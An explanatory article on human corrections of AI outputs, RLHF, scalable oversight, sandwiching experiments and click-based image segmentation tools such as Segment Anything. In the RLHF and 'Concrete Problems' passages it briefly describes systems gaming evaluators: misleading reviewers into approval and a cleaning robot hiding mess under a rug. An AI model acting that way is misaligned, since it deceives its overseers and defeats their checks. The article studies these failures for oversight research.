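# Human corrections of AI outputs and whether they scale to oversight

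## What human corrections are and what scalable oversight is for

People correct an AI system's outputs to fix them and to improve the system's later ones. A correction shows where an output is wrong, how it should change, or both. Many systems also learn from less detailed feedback, such as a choice between two answers. Scalable oversight means methods that aim to keep human supervision of AI reliable when human effort is scarce or the system outperforms its supervisor.

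Suppose an annotator is outlining a dog in a photograph. A model has proposed a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to the dog, but the mask includes a patch of lawn behind the hind legs. The annotator clicks on the grass, the model redraws the boundary, and she checks the result. Researchers call this alternation of model proposals and human corrections interactive segmentation. It takes no special knowledge to do well, because the mask is laid over the photograph and the annotator can see where the two don't match.

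Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject a four-thousand-line program written by a model that is a better programmer than he is. The program runs and passes its tests. If it mishandles some input that no test covers, the fault may be in two lines that look like all the others, and the reviewer may read them, miss the fault and still approve the program. Something close to this already happens at the companies that build the models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

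The annotator and the reviewer both look at an output and give a response that a system may learn from, so their tasks are formally the same. The goal of scalable oversight research is to make the reviewer's response as trustworthy as the annotator's.

### The four steps of a feedback protocol

A feedback protocol is the set of rules that determines what the person sees, which responses the interface accepts, and how the system uses them. In any such protocol, the system shows an output, the person judges it, the interface records a response, and the system updates something based on that response.

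Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, put these steps into symbols, which helps in finding where information goes missing. The thing on display is a target, 𝒯. The person's action leaves a measurement, m, which might be a button press, a slider position or a sentence. A translation algorithm φ then turns the measurement into a target and a number:

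φ: m → (𝒯, r_fb)

The number r_fb is the feedback value, which the learner uses to revise its estimate of what people want. A button press needs almost no processing by φ. For a spoken comment, φ can be a simple sentiment classifier that outputs −1, 0 or +1, but this discards any reason the person gave before learning starts.

Protocols also differ in who picks the target. Metz and colleagues call feedback reactive when the system selects the item for the person to respond to, and proactive when the person decides what deserves a response. The annotator with the dog works proactively within the image because she chooses where to click, so a missing click is ambiguous. The pixel may be right, or she may have overlooked an error or thought it too trivial to fix. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) therefore treats noticing and ignoring errors as part of the response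 protocol, along with correcting them.

The system receives a person's response but not the judgement behind it, so a careless approval and a careful one look identical in the log. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes several ways this judgement can fail. People make mistakes because they lack time or attention. They may see examples that leave out relevant facts. Or they may have all the facts and plenty of time but still find the example too hard to evaluate. More time fixes the first problem and showing more of the facts fixes the second, but neither helps much when the example is too hard for the person judging it.

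Sporring points out that the same mark can refine the current mask, train a model for later images, or do both. A correction that only fixes the current output is output repair, while one that improves the system on later cases produces lasting learning. The interface can look the same in either case.

### What different responses are worth

Designers choose which responses a protocol will accept, and the choice trades information against labour.

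| Response | Information for the learner | Work for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | One bit about the whole output | Reach a verdict on the whole |
| Score | A degree of quality | Reach a verdict and keep the scale steady from one output to the next |
| Preference | Which of two outputs is better, with no sign of whether either is acceptable | Read both outputs and choose |
| Marked location | Where an error lies and, if the mark has a label, the right value at that spot | Find the error and point to it |
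| Full correction | A replacement, whose differences from the original locate the errors | Find the errors and know how to mend them |
| Written critique | What is wrong and why, sometimes with a rule that covers other cases | Find the error, understand it and put it into words |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a comparison as the relative version of a rating, and a correction as the relative version of a demonstration, in which a person performs the task from scratch. A correction starts from what the system did, so it can also serve as a preference. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, notes that one can translate a correction into a comparison in which the corrected version wins. A comparison can't be translated into a correction, because a record that somebody preferred answer B to answer A doesn't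 contain an edit that would turn A into B.

A correction can be useful without being perfect. Sporring describes a line of work called coactive learning, in which the learner needs only a response that improves on its prediction. The guarantees for coactive learning depend on the feedback being informative, and an arbitrary correction may not be.

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports a finding that labellers took about three times as long to write feedback in words as to state a preference, and it describes this as little extra effort. Written feedback can include a reason, which a preference does not. A comment such as "It is inappropriate to create humor that targets specific professions" applies to a whole class of jokes, so a model might generalise from it without many further examples. Whether this is worth three times the labelling time depends on the task, and the ratio covers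 only people who had something to say.

A person must find an error before they can mark its location, repair it or write a useful critique, and this requirement matters more than the time these responses take. Approving, scoring or comparing outputs doesn't require finding any errors. A reviewer of a four-thousand-line program cannot mark a bug he has not seen, but he can still approve the program or say which of two programs he prefers. So as tasks become harder to judge, reviewers can give fewer informative responses but can still give uninformative ones, and the data doesn't show that they were guessing.

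### Learning from preferences

The best-known use of the low-effort responses is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A person could in principle supply the rewards, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this is impractical because the person would have to give a reward at least once per attempt, and the system would have to wait for it. In RLHF, people instead judge a sample of outputs at their own pace, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then trains against the reward model for as long as its developers like.

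The judgements usually take the form of preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for one input and a record of which one a person prefers. To learn from them, developers need a link between rewards, which nobody observes, and choices, which they do. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

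P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the output with the higher reward has a probability of about 73%. This rises to about 88% for a difference of 2 and about 95% for a difference of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

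Two properties of the formula matter for oversight. First, it depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding a hundred to every reward would change nothing. A person who compares two broken programs and picks the tidier one produces a valid data point, but it doesn't record that both are broken. Second, the reward is fitted to people's choices regardless of their reasons. If reviewers pick a subtly wrong answer over a right one in 73% of comparisons because it reads more confidently, the best-fitting reward for the wrong answer is one point higher than for the right one, and further training pushes the system towards answers of that sort. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also concludes that RLHF rewards a system for misleading people when it can trick them into approval.

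### Two meanings of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when a full evaluation takes too long to repeat often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designers would like the robot to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training episode, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether the floor has visible dirt, but a robot can do well on both by hiding the mess under a rug.

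"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for scalable oversight. The agent sees its true reward on a small fraction of episodes, but researchers score it on all of them. It has to learn which readily available signals predict the reward and when they stop predicting it. The simplest experiment the paper proposes also sets a standard for success. It reveals the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a toy control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and tests whether the agent learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward every time.

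Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising a model that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. It cites the 2016 paper for the idea, but the problem has changed. Amodei and colleagues assume that a correct evaluation exists but takes too much time or effort to use often; a user who lifts the rug will find the dirt. Under the 2022 definition, there may be nobody who could evaluate the model's work correctly, however long they spent on it.

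The criteria for success also differ. For Amodei and colleagues, success would mean that a system behaves, after a few careful evaluations, almost as well as if people had carefully evaluated everything. One can check this by doing the full evaluation on a sample. For Bowman and colleagues, success would mean that a person supervising a more capable system gets reliable results from it and has good grounds for confidence in them, even with no better judge available to confirm them. Hiring the same reviewer for ten times as many hours makes progress on the 2016 problem but might achieve nothing on the 2022 one.

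Later authors often treat the two problems as one. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) puts the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour under one heading. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers, in one sentence, agents that act faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stays closer to the 2022 meaning. It describes techniques by which less capable systems may oversee more capable ones, and cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

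The distinction has practical consequences. Bodkin and colleagues, who compare the two definitions, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. This fits the older definition better than the newer one, but it is suggestive at best, because comments measure attention rather than understanding, and a reviewer may read closely without commenting. Bodkin and colleagues also knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols from the scalable oversight literature in production.

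### Sandwiching

The 2022 definition makes oversight techniques hard to test. If a system outperforms its supervisors, no one can reliably grade the supervision. If the supervisors grade it themselves, a method that makes outputs look good will score as well as one that makes them good. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the oversight technique being tested to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or any material that experts have written. The experts then grade the outcome.

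Bowman and colleagues describe this research as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep trying to get the model to perform well until they are convinced it does, and experts then judge whether they are right. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the technique and start again. The aim is a technique reliable enough for the inner loop to succeed on the first attempt, because there would be no experts to run the outer loop for a truly superhuman system. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

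In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran an early, deliberately modest version of this design. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they used existing answer keys in place of experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that sounded helpful but was often wrong. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which a five-minute limit kept participants from reading in full. For each set, five people answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it, stating their confidence each time.

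| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher on both sets than the model's best result alone, and 18 and 28 points higher than they had without help. According to their notes, they learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic. They asked it about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, and cleared the conversation between questions to expose inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up, which let them check claims they otherwise couldn't.

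The confidence ratings are less encouraging. With the assistant, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, exceeding participants' accuracy. When the weighted vote reached 99%, the maximum confidence the interface allowed, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The researchers also saw participants accept false claims because they sounded plausible. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which would not be possible in real oversight of a superior system. The averages also exclude one person from each group of five, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model. The exclusion is defensible because sandwiching experiments need non-experts, but it is a large change to a sample that leaves only four people per task.

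A later reanalysis casts doubt on how much overseeing took place. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that on MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were significantly less likely to answer correctly. That pattern suggests a plain strategy: answer when you know, and defer to the model when you don't. Two parties with different gaps in their knowledge can beat either one alone in this way without anybody detecting a single error, and the advantage shrinks as models come to know everything their users know. (Long conversations may also just be a mark of hard questions, so the reanalysis is not decisive.)

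Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 people, using questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They chose these subjects so that participants would have little knowledge of their own to draw on. Each person answered four questions, and the model's answer was right on exactly three of them. Conversation with the model raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% participants would have reached by always accepting its answer.

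Researchers still use the sandwich design, now with newer models. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to writing the requirements document for a website, on the premise that non-experts find it easier to choose among options than to specify what they want. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model under supervision, the document met 36% of the intended requirements after free-form conversation and 55% after a structured series of choices. In the main tests, however, one language model played the non-expert and another did the expert's grading, so the result is evidence about people only to the extent that the two models behave as people would.

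## Correcting image masks with clicks

Researchers have timed annotators doing interactive segmentation and compared their masks with carefully painted reference masks. The results give some idea of how much work it takes to correct errors that are easy to see.

### From a rectangle to a finished mask

*Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (Benenson, Popov and Ferrari, 2019) describes a system that starts from a rectangle somebody has already drawn around the object, here the dog on the lawn. A neural network uses the photograph and the rectangle to label each pixel as object or background, which gives the first mask. The annotator then clicks near the centre of any region that is wrong. A positive click, made outside the mask, marks a region that belongs to the dog, and a negative click, made inside it, marks one that doesn't, such as the patch of lawn.

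The clicks go to a second network as numbers. A colour photograph consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. Benenson and colleagues add one channel that marks the inside of the rectangle and two for the clicks. Each positive click puts a disk, five pixels in radius, on one of these two channels, and each negative click puts a disk on the other. The network takes in all six channels and labels every pixel again.

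A disk of that size covers about 80 pixels, but a click on the lawn will often remove the whole patch. Benenson and colleagues taught the second network to do this by simulating clicks on errors in the first network's masks and training it to output the correct masks. They also tried blurring each click, or recording every pixel's distance from the clicks, but plain disks gave better masks. Recent papers still use disks. *UniPro* (2026) shrinks them to a radius of one pixel, and *Clore* (2026) passes them through a separate small network and adds the result to the image features.

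Models differ in whether they take the previous mask as input. Benenson and colleagues saw no improvement from feeding it back in as an extra channel. Later models such as RITM and Segment Anything do feed it back. *TriSegAgent* (2026) explains that this lets each click correct the existing mask instead of segmenting the object again.

The loop ends when the annotator decides the mask is good enough. The system can't check this itself because it has no correct mask to compare with its own.

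### Scoring masks and counting clicks

Researchers who want to score a mask compare it with a reference mask that they treat as correct. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the dog covers 10,000 pixels, and the first mask covers 9,500 of them plus 1,200 pixels of lawn. The mask and the dog share 9,500 pixels and together cover 11,200, so the IoU is 9,500/11,200, or about 0.85. A negative click removes 1,100 pixels of lawn, which reduces the combined area to 10,100 and raises the IoU to about 0.94. The 500 missing pixels are the dog's tail. A positive click recovers 450 of them and brings the IoU to about 0.985.

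The click on the tail raises IoU half as much as the click on the lawn, although a missing tail may be the more obvious error. IoU is calculated from pixel counts, regardless of what the pixels show, so a mask missing only the tail would score 0.95. For this reason, some studies also measure how closely the mask's boundary matches the true one.

A second measure is the number of clicks a system needs for IoU to reach a threshold, usually 90%, with a limit of 20 clicks. These benchmarks generally start without a rectangle, so the first click has to produce the first mask. If one click on the dog gives a mask with an IoU of 85% and the next raises it to 94%, the dog's count is 2. If a chair takes 5 clicks and a bicycle never reaches 90%, the bicycle counts as 20 and the average for the three objects is 9, which describes none of them well.

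### Two and a half million masks

Benenson and colleagues used simulated clicks to choose a design before involving annotators. Masks made from the rectangle alone had a mean IoU of 65%, and nine clicks raised this to 80%. Three rounds of three clicks, or two rounds of four or five, gave better masks than eight or nine clicks in a single round. One click often repairs a wide area, so an annotator who places all nine at once will use some of them on errors that the others would have fixed. Additional clicks helped less after about 15, when the network itself limited the quality of the masks.

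A team of 100 full-time annotators then corrected masks for 2.5 million objects from 300 categories in OpenImages, a public collection of photographs. Each object went through up to three rounds, days apart, with at most four clicks per round. For comparison, the team also painted a smaller set of reference masks by hand and annotated objects from COCO, an older dataset in which people had outlined objects with polygons.

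| Method | Mean IoU with reference | Boundary score | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of clicks | 84% | 75% | 34 s |
| COCO polygons | 82% | 65% | 108 s (estimated) |
| Painting by hand | 90% (agreement between two annotators) | 79% | 138 s |

Clicking is estimated to be three times as fast as drawing polygons, but nobody timed the two methods on the same objects with the same people. Benenson and colleagues took the drawing time reported for COCO and increased it, because the larger objects in their own sample had more corners (33.4 on average, against 24.5 across COCO). Their figure of 34 seconds for clicking also leaves out the time spent drawing the rectangle. The quality comparison may favour clicks too. The annotators painted the reference masks under the same written rules they followed when clicking, but COCO's annotators had never seen those rules, so the polygons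 may have lost some IoU because of differences over what to include, not careless drawing. The clicked masks do seem adequate as training data, since a segmentation model trained on them scored 53% and one trained on the polygons scored 52%.

The timings within the clicking task are more reliable because the interface logged them. Accepting a mask without a click took about 4 seconds. When annotators did click, the first click came after about 8 seconds and each further click took about 3 seconds, so they spent much of their time looking for errors. Smaller errors took longer to find. First clicks made after about 3 seconds landed on errors of around 1,700 pixels, and those made after about 8 seconds landed on errors of around 1,100. The average round lengthened from 10.8 seconds to 11.7 and then 11.9 as the remaining errors shrank.

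Four-click rounds took less time than three-click rounds. Benenson and colleagues suggest that annotators quickly use all four clicks on masks with large, obvious errors, while an annotator who stops at three has to decide that nothing else needs correcting. Annotators used all four clicks in 70% of cases and accepted the mask untouched in 2.1%, often fixing tiny details in masks that were already good. The researchers attribute this partly to the annotators caring more about quality than speed, and partly to the task, since pointing at a small fault is easier than deciding that a mask is good enough.

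The history of an object's clicks also predicted the quality of its mask. Benenson and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to five features. The most useful were how much the mask had changed in the last round and how far the clicks fell from it. The model had no access to the image, yet the 70% of masks it ranked highest had a mean IoU of 90%, compared with 70% for the rest. A project could use such a ranking to send the worst masks back for more work. The ranking still depends on a trusted standard, because the researchers had to fit the model on objects with reference masks, though 1% of the large COCO objects was enough.

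Some disagreements arose from the lack of a shared standard, and looking more closely at the image would not have resolved them. Benenson and colleagues gave 30 novices common but awkward cases without detailed rules, and the novices split almost evenly on whether a bottle's handle is part of the bottle and whether a truck's load is part of the truck. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but they acted on it by writing 42 sets of rules to cover 200 of the 300 categories and displaying the relevant set beside each image.

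### Why simulated clicks flatter a system

Collecting human clicks for a benchmark takes a lot of work, because each click responds to the mask a particular system has just produced, so every new system needs new clicks. Most researchers therefore replace the person with a rule. The rule finds the largest region where the current mask differs from the reference mask and clicks on the point in that region farthest from its edge.

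Variants of this rule were still standard in 2026. UniPro clicks on the centroid of the largest error, while *MEOW* (2026) tries 32 random points in the area of error and keeps the one farthest from the edge. *NegROI* (2026) describes the rule as an approximation to an oracle user who always clicks on the most informative mistake. *SelectAnyTree* (2026), which segments trees in laser scans, calls its first click a best-case placement, not a model of where a person would click.

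The rule works from the correct mask, so it never misses an error or marks a correct region as wrong. It also places clicks in the kinds of locations the network was trained on. TriSegAgent points out that developers train these systems on simulated annotators and benchmarks then test them with the same simulators. Benenson and colleagues warned in 2019 that this could make results over-optimistic. Click counts also leave out the time annotators spend looking, which was longer than the time spent clicking in Benenson and colleagues' own campaign.

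*RClicks* (Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the position of the clicks matters. The researchers collected 475,544 clicks through an online crowdsourcing platform. Each participant saw a photograph, then the target object cut out against a grey background, then the photograph again, and clicked on it. For later rounds, the researchers ran three segmentation models on the first clicks and had people click on the remaining errors. They trained a model on the collected clicks to predict the probability that a person would click on each pixel, and repeated the standard benchmark with clicks drawn from its predictions.

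Systems needed about 5–29% more of these clicks to reach 90% IoU than under the conventional rule. The gap was smallest for the smallest version of SAM 2 and largest for a very small version of the SimpleClick model. Using the least typical tenth of clicks instead of the most typical tenth raised the number needed by 3–79%, depending on the system and dataset. People who click in unusual places can therefore need many more clicks than a system's benchmark score implies.

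The 5–29% comes from a model of human clicking, not from people working through whole sessions. The model is imperfect but far better than the alternatives. On test images, its clicks were statistically indistinguishable from people's in 55% of cases, against 14% for a rule that favours the centre of the region. The researchers also showed participants the target, which working annotators don't have, and discarded clicks that missed it by more than a small margin. The experiment therefore records where people click once they know what is wrong, and excludes errors they would never have noticed. Sporring notes that the experiment did not measure human time.

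People may not click when they are free to choose how to mark an object. *BREPS* (2026) cites a study by Myers-Dean and colleagues in which people circled the object in more than 70% of cases and clicked in fewer than 15%.

Simulated annotators have also begun to influence attempts to automate the annotator's work. Several groups have trained multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, to place corrective clicks by imitating sequences that a rule generated from correct masks. Sporring cautions that successfully imitating a click generator doesn't show that the generator resembles a person. TriSegAgent instead has a multimodal model, with no extra training, choose clicks on three-dimensional medical scans without access to the correct mask. Like a human annotator, the model has to judge where the error is and may get it wrong.

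### Segment Anything and its AI verifiers

Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) are among the best-known tools for click correction. The first, released in 2023, produced masks from points or boxes, and SAM 2 extended this to video in 2024. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) followed in November 2025. Meta has since released SAM 3.1, an update that processes all tracked objects in a video together.

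Recent progress in click correction has been modest. On a benchmark of 37 datasets, the original SAM reached a mean IoU of 58.5% after one click and 82.1% after five. SAM 2.1 reached 66.4% and 84.3%, and SAM 3 reached 66.1% and 85.1%. SAM 3 adds the ability to outline every object in an image that fits a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat".

Training such a model requires labels that are complete as well as accurate, because an unmarked cat in the training data counts as something that isn't a cat. In Carion and colleagues' labelling process, one model proposes phrases for an image, and another proposes masks for each phrase. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask, and then a verifier checks whether the accepted masks cover every instance of the phrase. If they don't, a person adds, removes or edits masks with clicks in a browser tool. Annotators can also reject a phrase that is too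 vague to outline.

At first people did both checks, for mask quality and completeness, on 4.3 million pairs of an image and a phrase. Carion and colleagues then used the verdicts to train AI verifiers, which are versions of the language model Llama 3.2. Each verifier receives the image with the masks or boxes drawn on it and answers a multiple-choice question about it. To test the verifiers, they took cases that several people had judged, set one person's answer aside, and treated the majority of the others as correct. On mask quality, the verifiers agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time, and the people whose answers were set aside agreed 75% of the time. On completeness, the verifiers agreed 81.1% of the time and the people 81.8%.

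The human figures are low for a task in which everything is on the screen. Some of the disagreement may be about which of the five or six possible answers fits best, rather than whether to accept the mask. The test also treats the majority's answer as correct, so it can't reveal a mistake that most annotators share, and a verifier that learned from their verdicts would probably repeat it. Better models haven't settled the question of the bottle's handle. Carion and colleagues raise the same problem about a mirror and its frame. For one part of their test set, three people annotate each phrase, and the researchers score each prediction against the annotation it matches best.

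The AI verifiers more than doubled the speed of annotation. Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same images with fine-grained food and drink terms. Neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had been trained on this subject.

| Seconds per image and phrase | Person starts from the phrase | Person starts from proposed masks | Separate checks, all by people | AI checks, people correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
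| Object present | 236 | 205 | 207 | 152 |
| Object absent | 71 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| Usual mixture (88.5% absent) | 90 | 86 | 50 | 23 |

Most of the doubling in speed, from 50 seconds to 23, comes from phrases for objects that are not in the picture. These account for about 21 of the 27 seconds saved, given the usual mix of present and absent objects. Carion and colleagues include many such phrases to train the model not to find objects that aren't there. When the object is present and somebody may have to correct masks, the time falls only from 207 seconds to 152. Proposing masks alone saved very little time, and dividing the work into separate checks helped only with absent objects.

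A person needed over a minute to establish that something was absent from an image, while Benenson's annotators accepted a mask in 4 seconds. Carion and colleagues explain that their annotators often had to research an unfamiliar term before they could judge the image. Someone who doesn't know what a pastille looks like can't tell whether a photograph contains one, however closely they look.

Carion and colleagues infer from the verifiers' accuracy that all four methods give labels of similar quality. But another of their experiments suggests that human correction still helps. A model trained only on data from the new domain did worse with labels filtered by AI verifiers than with labels checked and corrected by people, mainly because of missing objects. Mixing in high-quality data from other domains eventually closed most of the gap.

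### Timings with current tools

Other studies from 2026 report savings of very different sizes. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), which labels the parts of objects that a robot should handle, reviewers accepted 76.6% of proposed masks unchanged, corrected 21.2% and rejected 2.2%. Reviewing a mask took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with about 90 seconds to draw one from scratch. Redrawing the rejected masks would add about 2 seconds to that average. Masks covering several objects took 10.4 seconds to review.

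For *ShadowTransfer* (2026), seven annotators marked shadows in overhead images. They averaged 4.8 minutes per image when they drew masks with help from SAM, and 75 seconds once they could correct the predictions of a model trained on their earlier work. Practice may account for part of this fourfold speedup, since they drew masks first and made corrections later.

Comparisons on the same images are rarer and smaller. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) compared manual and SAM-assisted outlining of snow avalanches on 25 radar images and found the assisted method about 60% faster. *Interactive Medical-SAM2 GUI* (2026) reports a trial in which four neurosurgeons outlined brain tumours in three cases. The tool cut their average time by 10.1%, which was not statistically significant in so small a trial. Sporring describes a study in which correcting a model's outlines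 saved up to 90% of the time on kidneys but at most 48% on tumours, with one annotator per timed task.

These studies measure different things, so their results can't be averaged. But they support the view that correcting a good proposal is usually faster than drawing a mask, and they are better evidence for it than the 2019 estimate of 108 seconds. Correction seems to save less time on tumours, perhaps because a tumour's edge is harder to judge than a kidney's, but the samples are too small to establish this.

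### Correcting many objects at once

A click on a mask changes one object. SAM 3 also accepts corrections by example, which apply to every similar object in the image. If a user types "striped cat" and the model misses one of the cats, the user draws a box around it and labels it positive. If the model has outlined a striped cushion, the user boxes it and labels it negative. The model then searches the whole image again using both the phrase and the example, so one box may recover several cats or remove several cushions. The examples have to fit the phrase, and boxing only the tail of a fish after typing "fish" leads to undefined behaviour.

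Carion and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who added one example at a time. Their score, out of 100, combines how accurately the model detects whether an object is present with how well its masks match the reference. Three examples raised the score by 21.6 points over the phrase alone. The resulting score was 2.0 points higher than when a simulated user repaired objects one by one with ideal corrections. The benefit levelled off after about four examples. Examples change which objects the model selects, but they can't fix poor outlines, which are the errors that remain once the selection is right. Switching to correcting individual masks at that point raised the score further. The simulated user picked its examples by comparing the output with the correct masks, so the test is generous in the same way as the click benchmarks.

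When a tool extends a user's correction to other objects, it can introduce new mistakes. *ISRS-DETR* (2026), a system for satellite and aerial images, takes a user's first click on an object and adds clicks on others that look similar. On a dataset of buildings, 0.4% of these added clicks landed on the wrong class of object or on the background, compared with 5.8% on a second dataset and 14.0% on a third, more difficult one. To catch the wrong clicks, the user has to check parts of the image that she never clicked.

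As models improve at drawing outlines, more of their remaining errors are whole objects that they miss or wrongly detect. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) compared SAM 3 and two other automatic methods with human labels of people in indoor scenes. In the most crowded scene, SAM 3 produced 3,596 detections where annotators had marked 2,128 people, and only 52% of the detections were right. The outlines were good across the three methods, with a mean IoU of 0.80–0.87. Correcting such output mostly means deleting false detections and adding missed people. *IndoorCrowd* recommends SAM 3 as a starting point for human correction because it misses few people, and false detections are easy to remove. An annotator can see a false detection on the screen and click it away, but she has to search the frame to find a missed person.

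Carion and colleagues found that this search takes even more time in video. Annotators took an average of 2,307 seconds per video and phrase when they started from the phrase alone, and 3,221 seconds, about 40% longer, when they had the model's proposals to check and correct. With the proposals, they marked 9% more objects.

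## How a correction changes what a system learns

If an image tool's mask of a dog wrongly includes a patch of lawn, clicking on the lawn corrects the mask immediately, but with many tools the click doesn't change how the next photograph is masked.

### Repair without learning

SAM 2, a video segmentation model, stores a user's corrections as prompts and keeps features of earlier frames in a memory, but its parameters never change. *Live Interactive Training for Video Segmentation* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a video in which a group of cards separates. SAM 2 kept losing cards, and adding them back took 14 corrections, or about 5.6 minutes of annotation. When the model learned from each correction, five were enough.

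A tool can also change its parameters in response to corrections without keeping those changes for later work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Medical Image Segmentation using Deep Learning with Image-specific Fine-tuning*, describe BIFSeg, which retrains the last part of its network on a user's scribbles separately for each scan. A system can also carry corrections forward without changing any parameters. Sporring describes MultiverSeg, which keeps finished images and their masks as examples and uses them when it segments the next image. RootPainter and Cellpose 2.0, two tools for biological images, retrain a model on the accumulated corrections as the work goes on.

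| System | What a correction changes | Where it can help |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | Stored prompts and a memory of frames | The same image or video |
| BIFSeg | The last block of the network | The same scan |
| LIT-LoRA (Yang and colleagues' system) | A small add-on to the network | Later frames of the same video |
| MultiverSeg | A stock of finished examples | Later images |
| RootPainter, Cellpose 2.0 | The network's parameters | Later images |

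The tool that produces the most accurate corrections may not produce the most accurate model afterwards. Sporring reports a test in which five people used two tools to outline organoids, small clusters of tissue grown in a laboratory. Outlining took 0.7 seconds per object with either tool. The outlines scored 0.76 for accuracy with CellPose and 0.72 with µSAM, a version of Segment Anything for microscopy. On separate test images, µSAM scored higher, with 0.51 against 0.42 for CellPose. Five annotators are too few to establish this reversal, and the two tools use different models, so the corrections may not have caused it.

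### What a response is worth to a learner

Sporring gives an equation for how much a system's predictions improve after a response. It measures error by log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the system gave to the right label. A pixel's loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and three bits if it was 1/8. The system's loss is the average over the evaluated pixels.

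The equation compares the actual learner with an ideal one. The ideal learner has the same record of images, displays and responses. It also knows how likely each possible labelling was at the outset and how people tend to respond, and it makes the best prediction that all this allows. The actual learner usually does worse, and the difference between their expected losses is its excess risk. The equation is then

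expected fall in log loss = I + a_before − a_after

Here I is the predictive information in the response, or how much the response lowers the ideal learner's expected loss. The other two terms are the actual learner's excess risk before and after it updates on the response.

Before the response, the actual learner's expected loss equals the ideal learner's loss plus a_before. The response lowers the ideal learner's loss by I, so afterwards the actual learner's expected loss equals that lower loss plus a_after. Subtracting the later expected loss from the earlier one gives the equation.

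Predictive information, I, is never negative, because the ideal learner can ignore a useless response. But a learner's excess risk can rise if it fits the correction badly, or fits it well but damages its predictions elsewhere. If excess risk rises by more than I, even a truthful and informative correction leaves the system worse off. An update can also improve the system by more than I if it removes an error the learner should already have avoided.

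The equation concerns averages over possible labellings and responses, so it guarantees nothing about a particular correction. It is exact only for log loss, and IoU would need a different analysis. Researchers generally can't calculate the terms on the right from a log of corrections, because that requires the ideal learner's knowledge. They can more easily measure the improvement on the left by having somebody independently label a random sample of pixels, then comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model gave to those labels.

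### One bit that helps more than two

Sporring works through an example with four pixels, two in image A and two in image B. The correct labels are background for the first three and foreground for the last. At the start the learner has no information, so all 16 labellings are equally likely, every label has a probability of 1/2, and the average loss is one bit. A person then marks the first pixel as background. This leaves eight labellings, removes the loss on that pixel and lowers the average to 3/4 of a bit. The learner is ideal, so its excess risk is zero throughout. The whole drop of 1/4 of a bit is therefore predictive information, because the correction gives one bit about one of the four pixels.

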